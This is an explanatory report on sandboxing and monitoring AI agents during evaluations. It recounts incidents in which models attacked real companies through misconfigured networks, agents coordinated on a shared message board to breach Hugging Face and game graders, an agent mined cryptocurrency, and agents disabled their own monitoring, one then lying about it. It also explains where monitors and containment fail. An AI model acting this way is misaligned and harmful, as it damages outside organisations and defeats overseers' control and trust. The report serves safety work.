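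The limit is this extreme because an AI that can talk freely might persuade its operator to let it out. Yudkowsky tested this in a role-play. He played the AI and persuaded people playing its guards to release it, even though they had a financial incentive to refuse. Other people later got the same result. These role-plays show that a guard's resolve is a poor safeguard, though they are weak evidence about what any particular AI could do. Babcock and colleagues conclude that people should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence, and that at a still higher level they should handle even its log files with great care.

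A sealed sandbox is probably a medium level of containment for a current agent. Testers have to store and update copies of the software packages the agent may need, and give up tasks that depend on the live web. Heavy containment, such as only letting the model pick answers from a list, would defeat the purpose of most tests because testers couldn't see how well the model uses tools.

Developers also have to consider what restrictions their colleagues will tolerate. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues warned about containers that are usable only until a researcher hits a limitation and breaks something essential to get around it. They thought this would happen if a container did not work with researchers' usual tools or was too tedious to configure. Moderate restrictions may therefore protect more than strict ones that staff switch off.

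AISI's sandboxing protocol classifies isolation by what it restricts. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from taking over the machine that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls which outside systems it can contact. These separate categories are more useful than a single scale when planning a test. A model that only answers questions needs little host isolation, while a hacking test needs a full set of tools and therefore much stronger host and network boundaries.

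### Air gaps, virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes

Developers can build these boundaries from several existing mechanisms, each of which leaves something open.

| Mechanism | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap: no physical connection to outside networks | Keeps the test machines off the internet | Logs, test results and hardware; connections that staff add to solve a technical problem; radio emissions |
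| Virtual machine: a simulated computer running inside a real one | Limits network traffic, separates tests on shared hardware, and blocks access to firmware | Faults in the virtualisation software; graphics chips that share memory with the real machine |
| Operating-system sandbox: rules about which files and resources a program may use | Blocks everything that the rules do not allow | Faults in the operating system; anything the rules allow by mistake |

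Babcock and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that even an air gap, seemingly the strongest of these, does not stop an AI from falsifying its test results, interfering with the monitoring or modifying the hardware. Air gaps are also rare in tests of language models. The model usually runs on specialised servers, separate from the sandbox where its commands take effect, so the sandbox needs at least one connection to the outside. Anthropic now recommends that this be the only connection and that its access keys stay outside the sandbox.

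Virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes depend on complicated software. In the two years before Babcock and colleagues' 2017 paper, people had found critical security flaws in every major product it examined, and they were still finding new ones at a rate that suggested many more remained. That survey is old, but there is little reason to think the problem has gone away, and models are now much better at finding such flaws.

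Setup mistakes may still be a more common problem than models breaking out of the sandbox. In August 2026 Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for both. In evaluations that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had made use of various misconfigurations, although none led to harm outside the sandbox.

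### Layers that fail separately

Babcock and colleagues recommend combining several mechanisms because any one of them may have a fault. An AI would have to get through an inner layer before it could start on the next one, and an alarm in an outer layer would give developers time to shut the AI down.

The benefit depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sandbox has three layers, each of which fails once in 100 runs, and that a model can reach the outside only when all three fail together. If the failures are independent, this happens once in a million runs:

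0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Over 100,000 runs, the team should expect 0.1 failures, which means about a 10% chance of at least one. If all three layers take their rules from the same settings file, and that file is wrong in one run in 1,000, this shared fault adds 100 expected failures.

| Sandbox | Expected failures in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1 |
| Three layers with a shared fault in one run in 1,000 | About 100 |
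| Four layers with the same shared fault | About 100 |
| Three layers with a shared fault in one run in 10,000 | About 10 |

A fourth layer adds almost no protection if it reads the same file as the other three. Making that file ten times more reliable prevents about 90 failures, so a team that already has several layers should usually look for what those layers have in common before adding another.

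A fault in a shared sandbox also tends to affect many runs at once. If the team runs its 100,000 attempts in batches of 100, sets up the sandbox once per batch, and gets one setup in 1,000 wrong, one batch is likely to be open from start to finish. A check before each batch that catches nine faults in ten would reduce the expected number of failures from 100 to 10. If the runs in a batch happen one after another, adding an alarm that ends the batch at the first outside connection would reduce that number to about 0.1. The alarm would help much less if all 100 runs started together.

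Software flaws also make the figures that assume independence too optimistic. A flaw is present in every run, rather than appearing at random in one run in 100, and once one agent has found it, similar agents may find it too. The 2017 paper therefore recommends dissimilar mechanisms, since two copies of the same virtual machine software would have the same flaws.

OpenAI adopted a version of this approach after the Hugging Face incident. It now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run inside virtual machines, with separate network controls on the sandbox and on the surrounding cluster of computers. The company has also added controls to prevent a sandbox from changing its own network boundary. A model that controlled that boundary could get around every other network rule too.

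A monitor can make the same mistake as the model it checks. Anthropic tested some newer monitors, which review a model's reasoning after the fact, on transcripts of the company's incidents. They would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A rule that flagged outside connections would not have depended on that reasoning.

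### An open connection at four companies

Several incidents, including the worst, started with a single setup error. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests AI models for hacking ability, had built environments in which a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden string. The machines in these environments had live internet access. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that the firm corrected the problem the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026).

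Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what three Claude models did with the connection. The models' prompts stated that they had no internet access but did not limit where they could look for the string.

One fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and broke into its systems. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason. Twice it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

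Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. When automatic scanners began installing the package, the model assumed they were part of the exercise too.

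The third model, an internal research model, searched about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the application was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. The earliest was in April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. By 30 July it had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

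While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other work, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or program watching the network would have had plenty of time to intervene.

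Casar (2026), a US congressman, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from these environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. He also argued that the company's answers gave no indication that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a fair criticism of its systems before July, because Anthropic has acknowledged that it relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment, and generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

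Other companies' models used the same open connection. In the week after Anthropic's disclosure, Meta said that its recently released model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a security flaw in an outside service during a test with Irregular. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* reports that Meta learned of this from Irregular. The model altered part of the other company's internal environment, according to Samaa TV's *Meta says AI model hacked third-party service during evaluation*. Griffin and Metz also report that OpenAI models had used a misconfiguration to hack an institution's website in the same Irregular evaluation. That breach is separate from the one at Hugging Face.

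Google disclosed its case last. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told all four companies in late July and regarded the breaches as one issue. The companies disclosed them to the public one at a time until the middle of September, so a single fault at a supplier could look like a series of unrelated accidents.

The four companies had separate models, staff and safety procedures, but these did not affect whether the network was open. A supplier that serves most of an industry can introduce the same fault for all its customers. Relying on one supplier also made the repair quick, since that firm could close the connection for everyone.

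### Tests with the internet left on

AISI had a similar incident in the same month, but it had given its agents internet access deliberately. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute ran seven models 122 times in total to compare two simulated networks, after deliberately switching off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

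Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

The behaviour varied greatly between models. It occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. The 21% is not a reliable rate for Mythos 5, because most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, and the model's runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found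 and used them.

AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, about three days after it began. Its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and within about an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. This was much faster than at Anthropic, even though AISI's network was open by design, because AISI had general security monitoring running. But that monitoring was not built to follow the evaluation. In a sealed sandbox, any outside connection is a fault and can set off an alarm. AISI's agents were allowed to go online, so a connection alone did not indicate a fault, and staff had to rely on the agent doing something that looked odd.

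### Realism and isolation

AISI opened the network because the agents had to download tools for the task and because it wanted to give the models the same conditions as a capable human attacker. A sealed test might underestimate what they could do. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Developers can store copies of tools inside the sandbox, so the need for tools is a weak reason to give an agent live internet access. However, a service has to deliver those copies, and the agents escaped through such a service before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI now isolates, restricts or replaces any service that its sandboxes can reach. It allows high-risk work to use only a cached internet service, which supplies saved pages for particular purposes. These measures take effort to maintain, but they let an agent read documentation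 or install software without being able to contact outsiders.

Realism is a better reason for live access when a test is meant to show how a model behaves online. Even then, live access makes most of the six requirements harder to meet. Web pages change, so nobody can reproduce the test exactly. Accounts and messages that an agent leaves on public sites remain after the developers reset the sandbox, and other agents can find them, as happened at AISI. The score may also be misleading, because the agent may find a published answer instead of working one out.

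Realism can also cause problems in a sealed test. Hacking exercises often include lifelike companies, websites and staff, so a model that reaches a real company by accident cannot easily tell it from a fictional one. One fictional company shared its name with a real website, which made this harder. The test's designers could easily have avoided the overlap by using a domain ending such as ".test", which is permanently reserved so that no real company can use it.

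On balance, it makes sense to seal a test off from the internet unless it is specifically meant to examine behaviour online. AISI used to allow internet access by default in its hacking tests, but staff must now justify it. It is also building finer network controls for these tests, like those it already used in its other evaluations. Anthropic makes a similar exception for outside testers who need access, and decides with them whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its declared scope. It is too early to know how well such monitoring works on the live internet, where an agent can do harm with one message.

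### Misconfiguration and misalignment

Anthropic initially judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompts had given Claude false information about the network. An Irregular spokesperson likewise said that the Meta case involved no sandbox escape. Strong evidence supports this view. Models from four companies attacked real systems in the same faulty environments, and Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

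But Anthropic revised its verdict in September after a closer investigation. The original verdict had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and the company now says this did not justify such strong claims. It identified two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness (a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm).

The best evidence comes from restarting the models partway through their transcripts with altered information. Clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation led Mythos 5 to acknowledge possible harm more often, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to see the results as signs of a real system, so the model could evidently read the evidence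 correctly when it had no attack in progress.

The other two models gave different results. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clear statement of scope would probably have helped. The internal research model had originally stopped by itself, which Anthropic first presented as a hopeful sign, but it carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

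Further evidence came in October from AISI's incident, in which the network was open on purpose. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of reruns from a particular point, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Mythos 5 often continued even after AISI told it repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. Since the reruns started from a point that Mythos 5 had reached, they do not show how often the other models would have reached it. However, the models behaved very differently in the same situation, and a fault in the environment cannot explain that difference.

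In a number of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. However, some agents took unsanctioned actions even with correct instructions.

Both explanations are needed because the two probabilities multiply. Suppose the network is open by mistake in one run in 1,000, and a model with an open network attacks a real system 80% of the time. That gives 80 attacks in 100,000 runs. A better model that attacks 30% of the time would reduce this to 30. Keeping the original model but reducing open networks to one run in 100,000 would reduce it to 0.8. The 80% and 30% figures are close to the rates for Mythos 5 and its successors in Anthropic's simulated test with no permitted solution.

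On these figures, fixing the network is by far the better remedy for sealed tests, and developers can do it immediately. It doesn't help with tests that need the internet, or with internal deployment, where employees deliberately connect the model to outside systems. In those cases, developers depend much more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring. Anthropic's early emphasis on misconfiguration was a reasonable guide to what to fix first, but it made the incidents look less relevant to ordinary work than they were.

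### An acceptance check before a run

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the network was open, though they could have found out by simply trying to connect from inside the sandbox. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. Their designs suggest a check for each of the six requirements that staff can run before the model under test starts work.

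| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| Controlled channels | Try to contact a server that the team owns outside the sandbox, using the agent's own permissions. Repeat with each network layer switched off in turn. |
| Trustworthy logs | Record a test entry, then try to change it from inside the sandbox. |
| Reliable checks | Confirm that the attempts to connect raised an alarm, and that the stop command ends a harmless run. |
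| Reproducibility | Save the prompt, software versions and settings, then rebuild the environment from that record. |
| Secure reset | Leave a file in the sandbox, reset it and look for the file. |
| Isolation between tests | Leave a note in every service the sandbox can reach, and look for it from another sandbox. |

Switching off one network layer at a time matters because a blocked connection shows only that at least one layer works. If the connection opens when one layer is off, the others were not blocking it. The last check would probably have drawn attention to OpenAI's shared package service, where agents could leave messages without exploiting any flaw.

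Staff are unlikely to think of everything that a capable model would try. Anthropic therefore asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This test may itself be unsafe, so it should run without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The results also depend on the model reporting honestly. An escape is very informative, but a failed attempt is only moderate evidence that the sandbox is secure, especially if the evaluation will later give thousands of agents much more time.

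The team should then read the prompt. Anthropic wants every prompt to state which targets and actions are in scope, and to express limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as simulated. Testers should also check that the task has a permitted solution and that no fictional target has the name of a real one.

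When an outside firm builds the environment, the developer's own staff should run the connection test from inside it. A written assurance from Irregular could have been based on the same misunderstanding that left the network open. One named person should have the authority to block the run if any check fails.

A passing result does not stay valid for long. OpenAI warns that security gaps often appear through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, so staff should repeat the quick checks, most of which they can automate, before each batch and after any change to the network or shared services. Checking will still miss security flaws that neither the staff nor the model has found, and an agent has a long time to find one during a 34-hour run.

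## Watching unattended runs and stopping them

A sandbox that passes every check may still have a flaw that an agent finds many hours into a run, so something has to watch what the agent does. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes such a case, which occurred while an Alibaba-affiliated team was training an agent called ROME to carry out programming and other computer tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

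The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as loose rules for outgoing traffic or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The team found in the logs that the agent had started the commands that caused the traffic. ROME had used graphics chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and had once opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. No task prompt included instructions to do either, and the agent did not need to do them to finish its work.

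The training curves had shown no sign that the agent was mining cryptocurrency, because a grader that only checks whether a program passes its tests gives the same score either way. A limit on the chip time each sandbox can use would have been a more direct way to catch the mining.

The timing and the logs are good evidence that the agent started this activity, but weaker evidence of why it did so. The paper attributes the activity to RL and rules out the task prompts as the cause. However, files in a task can also contain instructions, and the team later planted harmful instructions in code repositories and tool descriptions to train the agent to resist them. Measuring how often the behaviour occurred at successive checkpoints would help show whether RL had made it more common.

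In response, the team searched the logs of its whole dataset for similar behaviour, built tasks with hidden security traps, and trained the agent on examples of avoiding them. These measures may well make the agent safer, but alarms like the firewall's are still needed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour when they occur.

The risk grows when a developer runs thousands of agents at once. The agents encounter the same faulty infrastructure and can find traces of one another in the services they share.

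### Sixty-eight days at OpenAI

On 12 May 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI left the first note for other agents. Agents stuck on broken or impossible tasks used a shared service for software packages as a message board. Staff detected the activity behind the Hugging Face break-in, and began to stop it, 68 days after the first note. OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to reconstruct what staff noticed and what they decided.

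| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response | Days before 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking other agents for a file | None recorded | 68 |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not learn of the board | About 54 |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation | Staff let the run continue | 22 |
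| 4–6 July | The package service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the known flaw | 15 to 13 |
| 7 July | The repaired service was running | Staff restarted the hacking evaluations | 12 |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice | 8 to 6 |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later | 0 |

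The best opportunity to prevent the break-in was probably the 27 June alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and found that the agents were using the package service to post messages to each other and to reach other systems. The staff on call still advised that the run did not have to stop.

Looking for weaknesses is normal in a hacking test, which may explain the decision, but these agents were scanning OpenAI's own network instead of their assigned targets. They had also gained administrator access to the package service the day before, but responders didn't discover this until 5 July. A pause on 27 June would have come 14 days before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day as the technical report, omits this alert from its timeline.

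The next opportunity came late on 4 July, when heavy use by the agents brought down the package service. Responders took it offline the next day and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect.

The repair had some effect, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed on 6 July. But agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest run in METR's data began. OpenAI had fixed a flaw in the software but had not dealt with the agents' reasons for attacking it, since the unsolved tasks were still in the evaluation. According to METR, OpenAI's researchers restarted with tens of thousands of agents, when it would have been more cautious to begin with a few and watch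 them closely.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not stop the attack. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR suspects some outside process killed them but does not know which. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. In its first public statement, OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

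Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert on 19 July concerned separate attacks on OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI staff connected these attacks to the break-in on 20 July, when they found credentials that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen. OpenAI therefore discovered its part in the break-in only because its agents had also attacked its own systems.

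Even then, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert at 12:03 UTC and the first steps to stop the runs. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

This record of decisions comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR investigated the agents' behaviour with a member of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but the agreed scope excluded how OpenAI detected the behaviour and responded to it.

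### How agents drew one another in

METR and Redwood estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents running exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of the 1,200 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

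The main message board grew from a request for ideas by an agent with an impossible task on the evening of 8 July. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. In the first hours, most messages were about valid solutions to the agents' tasks, but by 10 July most were about ways to trick the grader. On 11 July an agent showed that it could read files from a Hugging Face server, and the others quickly changed direction. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in it.

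Agents also divided up the work. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 random transcripts contained work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments for the group even though this was likely to ruin their own tasks. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they were not supposed to have.

Messages from other agents could override an agent's hesitation. One agent paused because it reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had approved anything. OpenAI also describes agents that called the attack unethical and left, and a few that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

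Those refusals are encouraging, but they did not protect Hugging Face. When agents can share what they find, the least cautious ones matter more than the average agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. About two should get out if the agents are isolated, but if one of them posts its method on a board that 1,200 others read, all of those agents can use it.

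METR and OpenAI give somewhat different accounts of the agents' motives. OpenAI mostly describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, so that they could make a forbidden answer look legitimate. OpenAI reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, which supports METR's account.

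The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that METR's investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. They found no sign that it lied to them, but it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was describing. This weakens METR's account, especially its conclusions about motives, which depend more on summaries that the investigators could only spot-check. The message count is fairly reliable because the board survived in storage.

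A monitor that reads one transcript at a time may not recognise this kind of activity early enough, because an agent asking for a missing file looks harmless on its own. The activity looks suspicious when a package service fills up with requests from supposedly isolated agents. METR's initial inspection suggested that, in the part of the service that held the main board, less than 5% of the entries around the messages came from legitimate use. The earliest known file that agents wrote to the service dates from 20 April, 90 days before detection, so an alarm for files written by agents could have gone off three weeks before the first note.

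### What might have stopped it

OpenAI has since tested several safeguards that it uses in its products but had not used in these evaluations. All the results come from the company's own tests, and METR did not assess them.

OpenAI compared its usual short research instructions with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the product setup could reduce models' attacks on systems outside their task during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The technical report attributes this reduction to ChatGPT's setup in one place and to that of Codex, the company's coding product, in another. OpenAI locked away the main research model soon after the incident, so the experiments may have used a different one.

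If the figure is right, clearer instructions are an easy improvement that still lets a model attack its permitted target, but they are not a complete solution. METR found that the original prompts had already told the agents to use only the intended flaw, and agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. If 700 of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack, even a 100-fold reduction leaves seven. Those seven might achieve much less because they would have fewer others to learn from, but a test of agents working alone cannot show how much less.

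OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on transcripts from the incident. Before an action that needs special permission happens, a second model checks it and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI reports that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. Checking actions beforehand is a major advantage over sending an alert later. In an unattended run, however, there is no user to ask, so the system would have to block doubtful actions itself, including some harmless ones.

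Before July, OpenAI used models to monitor other models' reasoning and actions in many training runs and most internal coding, but not in the evaluations involved in the incident. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, which is consistent with the replay that Business Today reported.

The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about hacking for days, but OpenAI had improved its monitors specifically to find the behaviour in this incident. A harder test would run the monitors on recordings of other incidents that nobody had used to adjust them, mixed with ordinary runs to measure false alarms. Anthropic's newer monitors missed the company's worst incident. OpenAI's live alert in September 2026, when a model in training reached the internet, is better evidence than a replay.

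Someone would also have had to act on an earlier alert for it to help. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but the run continued.

### Monitoring at scale

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also requires monitoring whenever its Astra models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). The detectors pass suspicious cases to models that read the reasoning and tool use, and more powerful investigators can examine the full transcript. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads.

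A developer would use stages to reduce the number of alerts people have to read. As an invented example, suppose a company runs 100,000 attempts a day and ten are dangerous. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces about 1,009 alerts. People would need 168 hours a day to read them at ten minutes each. A second monitor might keep 90% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves about eight real alerts and ten false ones, which one person can read in three hours.

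The second stage makes the work manageable but misses another dangerous run, so the system now misses about two in ten. More sensitive monitors would catch more dangerous runs but also raise more false alarms. Staff who see too many false alarms may start to dismiss real alarms, as Anthropic found with the people reviewing its training environments.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what it is really doing, so a monitor that relies on that reasoning will miss some misbehaviour. Alarms on the surrounding systems do not depend on the model's reasoning. A firewall exposed ROME's mining, and security and system monitoring raised OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. OpenAI is adding more such sensors, as well as decoys. A decoy might be a fake password that no legitimate task needs, so any attempt to use it should raise an alarm.

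These alarms, by contrast, can show that a machine is scanning the network but not why, so staff may settle on an innocent explanation. Monitoring the agent's reasoning could have helped the responders on 27 June, who knew where the scanning came from but apparently did not see how serious it was. It could also have saved the ROME team from looking for an intruder.

### Severity levels and the 30-minute rule

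Staff need to know which alerts require action. In October 2026 the US standards agency NIST, with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. Their definition of a control incident, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, covers significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or means of oversight. Under this definition, the scanning on 27 June was an incident even though no outsider had yet suffered harm.

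OpenAI is developing its own severity levels. Attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and attacks on another organisation's security controls will trigger escalation. During RL, staff will contain misbehaviour immediately, correct it while training continues or correct it before the next run, depending on its severity.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

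Under the new rule, staff who are unsure whether a severe alert is real must pause the run. On 27 June the run continued because the people on call saw no need to stop it. If the rule had applied and the alert had counted as severe, they could have continued only by showing that the alert was false. They would have had to pause the run, because their own investigation had confirmed that the activity was real.

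Suppose a pause costs $100,000 in idle computers and delay, and would prevent a break-in costing everyone affected $50 million. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 in 500 (100,000 / 50,000,000). A research team bears the whole cost of the pause but only part of the cost of a break-in, so it will tend to demand stronger evidence before pausing. Agreeing on a rule beforehand reduces the effect of this bias.

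Pausing a run after an hour can still be too late. On 11 July, the credentials appeared on the message board 26 minutes after an agent first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server. A pause after an hour would have prevented most of the attack, which lasted more than two days, but not the posting of the credentials. OpenAI is therefore building tools to end an evaluation when nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Those tools need regular testing too, because the automatic stop failed in the September case.

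A system that automatically ends a run after every suspicious action would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, especially in hacking tests. A reasonable compromise is to stop a run automatically when the agent crosses a boundary that no task should cross, such as the edge of its sandbox, and have people judge ambiguous behaviour. Pausing a run instead of ending it also preserves the evidence and makes a false alarm less disruptive.

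### Authority to stop and restart

OpenAI says it will specify who can pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. Its tools should also let responders halt every evaluation or agent of a given type across the company. Without such tools, someone who decides to stop an evaluation first has to find all its runs.

Restarting a run should require more authority than stopping it. Anyone on call should be able to stop a run without first convincing its owner, since an unnecessary pause is usually easy to reverse. Someone who has seen all the earlier warnings should decide whether to restart it, and should take longer to decide. On 7 July, those warnings would have included the late-May sighting and the 27 June alert, which together suggested that agents would look for another route once staff had closed the first.

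The late-May sighting did not help the July response because the people leading the response did not know about the message board. In September, the company began to introduce a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Such a process works only if staff report strange behaviour before they know whether it is serious. A shared log of every sighting, which responders have to check when an alert arrives, would help them connect events that different teams noticed weeks apart.

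### Quarantining the weights

Somebody can start a model again after its runs are ended, so OpenAI quarantined the research model. It moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing their encryption keys. OpenAI also stopped training and running models derived from the research model.

This search took longer than the rest of the response. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped and that the weights were locked down. OpenAI says all training and use of the main model ended on 25 July. On 29 July, nine days after the company connected its agents to the break-in, it shut down another checkpoint that had seen little use. An up-to-date register of checkpoints, derived models and where each one runs would make such a search much faster.

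Quarantine does not remove what the agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts created by agents, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and began rebuilding the compromised systems. After such a break-in, staff have to assume that any shared system the agents reached may still contain passwords, accounts or instructions that other agents could find.

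Locking the model away also made the investigation harder. METR could not question the research model, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. Anthropic learned much about its incidents by restarting its models partway through the original transcripts with altered information. A developer could keep one sealed copy of a model, without network access, for such experiments, though any copy of a dangerous model could be stolen or misused.

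### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened monitoring during internal coding work. On 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's Slack history, and it treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In a case discovered on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent was changing a program to match a reference version that had no monitor. It removed the program's monitor and then told the user it had not.

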